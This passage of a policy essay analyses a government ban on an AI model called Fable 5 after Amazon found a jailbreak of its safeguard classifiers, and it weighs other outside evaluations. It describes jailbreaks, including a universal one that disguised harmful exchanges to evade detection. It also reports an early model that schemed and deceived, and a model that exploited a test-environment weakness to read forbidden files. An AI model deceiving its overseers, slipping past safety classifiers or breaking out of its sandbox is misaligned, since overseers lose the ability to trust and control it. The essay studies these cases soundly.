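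Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If that is right, finding one is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Suppose that one release in ten is unsafe, and that testers can find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of unsafe releases and 90% of safe ones. Finding one in a model then raises the chance that it is unsafe from 10% to only 10.5%.

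A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence. If testers could find one in 60% of unsafe releases and only 5% of safe ones, finding one would raise the chance that a release is unsafe from 10% to 57%. Nobody has said publicly that Amazon found such a jailbreak.

To measure how much the bypass helped an attacker, Anthropic gave other models the same tasks:

| Task in Amazon's report | Other models that could do it |
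|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models |
| Demonstrate how to exploit the one vulnerability | Every model tested, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to 4.8 |

This is a good use of rival comparison because the question was narrow and other people could check the answer. If even Haiku, one of Anthropic's smallest models, could write the demonstration, Fable 5 gave an attacker very little by writing it. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, saying that other companies' models, including Chinese ones, could review code for flaws in much the same way. The signatories use these models to defend systems, so they had an interest in getting Fable 5 back.

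But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained from the model. Kahn reports that they gave it code with known vulnerabilities. Such a test can't show whether the same method would have uncovered flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. To confirm this, an independent team would have had to spend time testing how much the bypass could unlock.

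The Center for AI Safety explains that Anthropic had decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, so if people can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the public effectively has Mythos 5. Amazon's finding showed that people could get past them for one fairly harmless kind of task, which is a reason to investigate further but not proof that the other safeguards would fail.

It was also unclear what counted as a failure. At launch, Anthropic said it designed the blocks to cover work with both offensive and defensive uses. After the relaunch, it published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't stop, which classed fixing simple or already known flaws as harmless. Anthropic says the classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method got past only those blocks. That may well be true, but the company would have been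 in a stronger position if it had published the list before anyone found the bypass.

### Whether officials treated other models the same way

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department on 18 June whether it had tested every model against the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the directive.

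The complaint has some merit. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). A universal jailbreak is more serious than the kind Amazon reported, yet the government imposed no export controls on GPT-5.5.

An administration official told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's own tests support this. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 34%. A criminal who fully jailbroke Fable 5 would have a much better hacking tool than one who fully jailbroke GPT-5.5, so treating the two models differently can be consistent.

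However, this argument supports the directive only if Amazon's bypass gave access to the extra ability, or probably could have. Officials would therefore need evidence about the bypass as well as the model. They may have had it, but Anthropic says they didn't share it with the company on 12 June.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed its models to be used in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. But Kahn cites an anonymous source who suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by choosing Moussouris, whom the administration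 saw as a "radical Democrat". If that is accurate, officials' response depended partly on who did the review.

### What ended the ban

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which fits Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

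If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. More importantly, the 99% applies to one technique, and a new technique would need its own test.

CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is a problem for the government's case, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, the retest alone doesn't explain why the model was too dangerous on 12 June but safe enough on 30 June. CAISI may have meant only that the safeguards were strong compared with other companies', but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's one-sentence summary.

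Anthropic also made promises in return for getting its models back. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The company had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. An outsider therefore can't tell how much the tests influenced the decision and how much the bargaining did.

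The ban may have interrupted the most useful test, because UK AISI was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards at launch and the directive covered foreign nationals everywhere. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that shutting out allies' safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments need in a crisis. A narrower order could have blocked public access while letting evaluators in Britain and the United States find out how far the bypass went.

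The episode had a clearer effect on later releases. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will help the government's evaluators. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

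### Warnings that developers could act on themselves

Outside testers usually have to persuade the developer, because nobody else can act on their findings. Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived people at such high rates. According to Anthropic's system card, much of the problem came from the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic changed the training and released a later version.

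Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had warned about, but it is unclear how much Apollo's warning influenced this, because Anthropic's own testers had seen similar behaviour and might have made the same changes anyway. The evidence that the released version was better also came from Anthropic's tests, and a second assessment by Apollo would have been more convincing.

Government testers have also prompted fixes. In September 2025, Anthropic described how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked versions of its classifiers, including prototypes it had not yet deployed. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to escape detection, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which was already public. Combined with another attack, the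 flaws could let someone take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Neither Apollo nor the government testers could stop a launch, but the developers still acted, probably in part because each problem had a remedy much less drastic than cancelling the model. The cases are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if, a month before a launch, an evaluator found a danger that would take six months to fix.

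### GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face breach

In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of trusted partners. Sobhan reports that it did so at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The intervention clearly changed the release before the public had the models. But it is hard to learn anything about the models' safety from it, because Chatham House attributes the government's pressure to security concerns and mentions no particular test result. Officials may have had worrying evidence, or they may have wanted more time after the trouble with Fable 5. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a company that did. Chatham House adds that restrictions just before a release do nothing to slow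 the development of more powerful models.

The Hugging Face breach shows the limits of a review after the event. METR's investigators helped examine the intrusion but could not undo it, and they had no release to stop because the model was still in testing.

A review of this kind can still affect what a developer does next. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and paused a large training run. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to METR's review and how much to the breach itself, which would have embarrassed OpenAI into acting even if no outsider had investigated.

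### Findings that the public never hears about

These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often outside findings change releases. Developers usually control whether an outside finding appears in a system card, and they have more reason to include a problem they fixed than one they ignored.

Suppose evaluators make 100 serious findings and developers act on 50. If the public hears about 80% of the findings that led to action but only 10% of the others, it will know about 40 that led to action and five that didn't. Developers would seem to act on 89% of serious findings, although the true figure was 50%.

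The published record can also make outside checks look less effective than they are. If an evaluator's private warning leads a developer to delay a model by two months, and the release date wasn't yet public, outsiders see only an ordinary launch, or nothing if the developer abandons the model. They also can't see when a developer fixes a weakness because it expects a demanding evaluator to find it. We don't know whether these cases are more common than unpublished cases in which a check failed.

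Developers also influence how serious a published finding appears. During outside tests of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but it also chose the severity rating itself, which was low. Its draft scale for jailbreaks gives the lowest possible score to any jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do, however easy it is to use. Amazon's bypass would presumably have scored close to the lowest. CNAS proposes a different scale that also covers whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or for long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

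We know so much about Fable 5 because the company and the government argued in public. If Amodei had agreed on 12 June to patch the bypass or pause access, the episode might have received only a sentence in a later system card. The same finding from Amazon would then have looked like a routine success for outside testing.

Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days over a kind of weakness it had already disclosed in its system card. Another company might decide it is safer to give outside testers less time or to describe their findings more vaguely.

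CNAS suggests a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each one, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity before anyone decided on a response. The process would have answered the main questions about Amazon's bypass, including whether other models had the same weakness. It would also create a list of findings that no developer had selected. Outsiders could use the list to measure how often findings lead to changes, but only if the government published what each company did in response, including when it did nothing.
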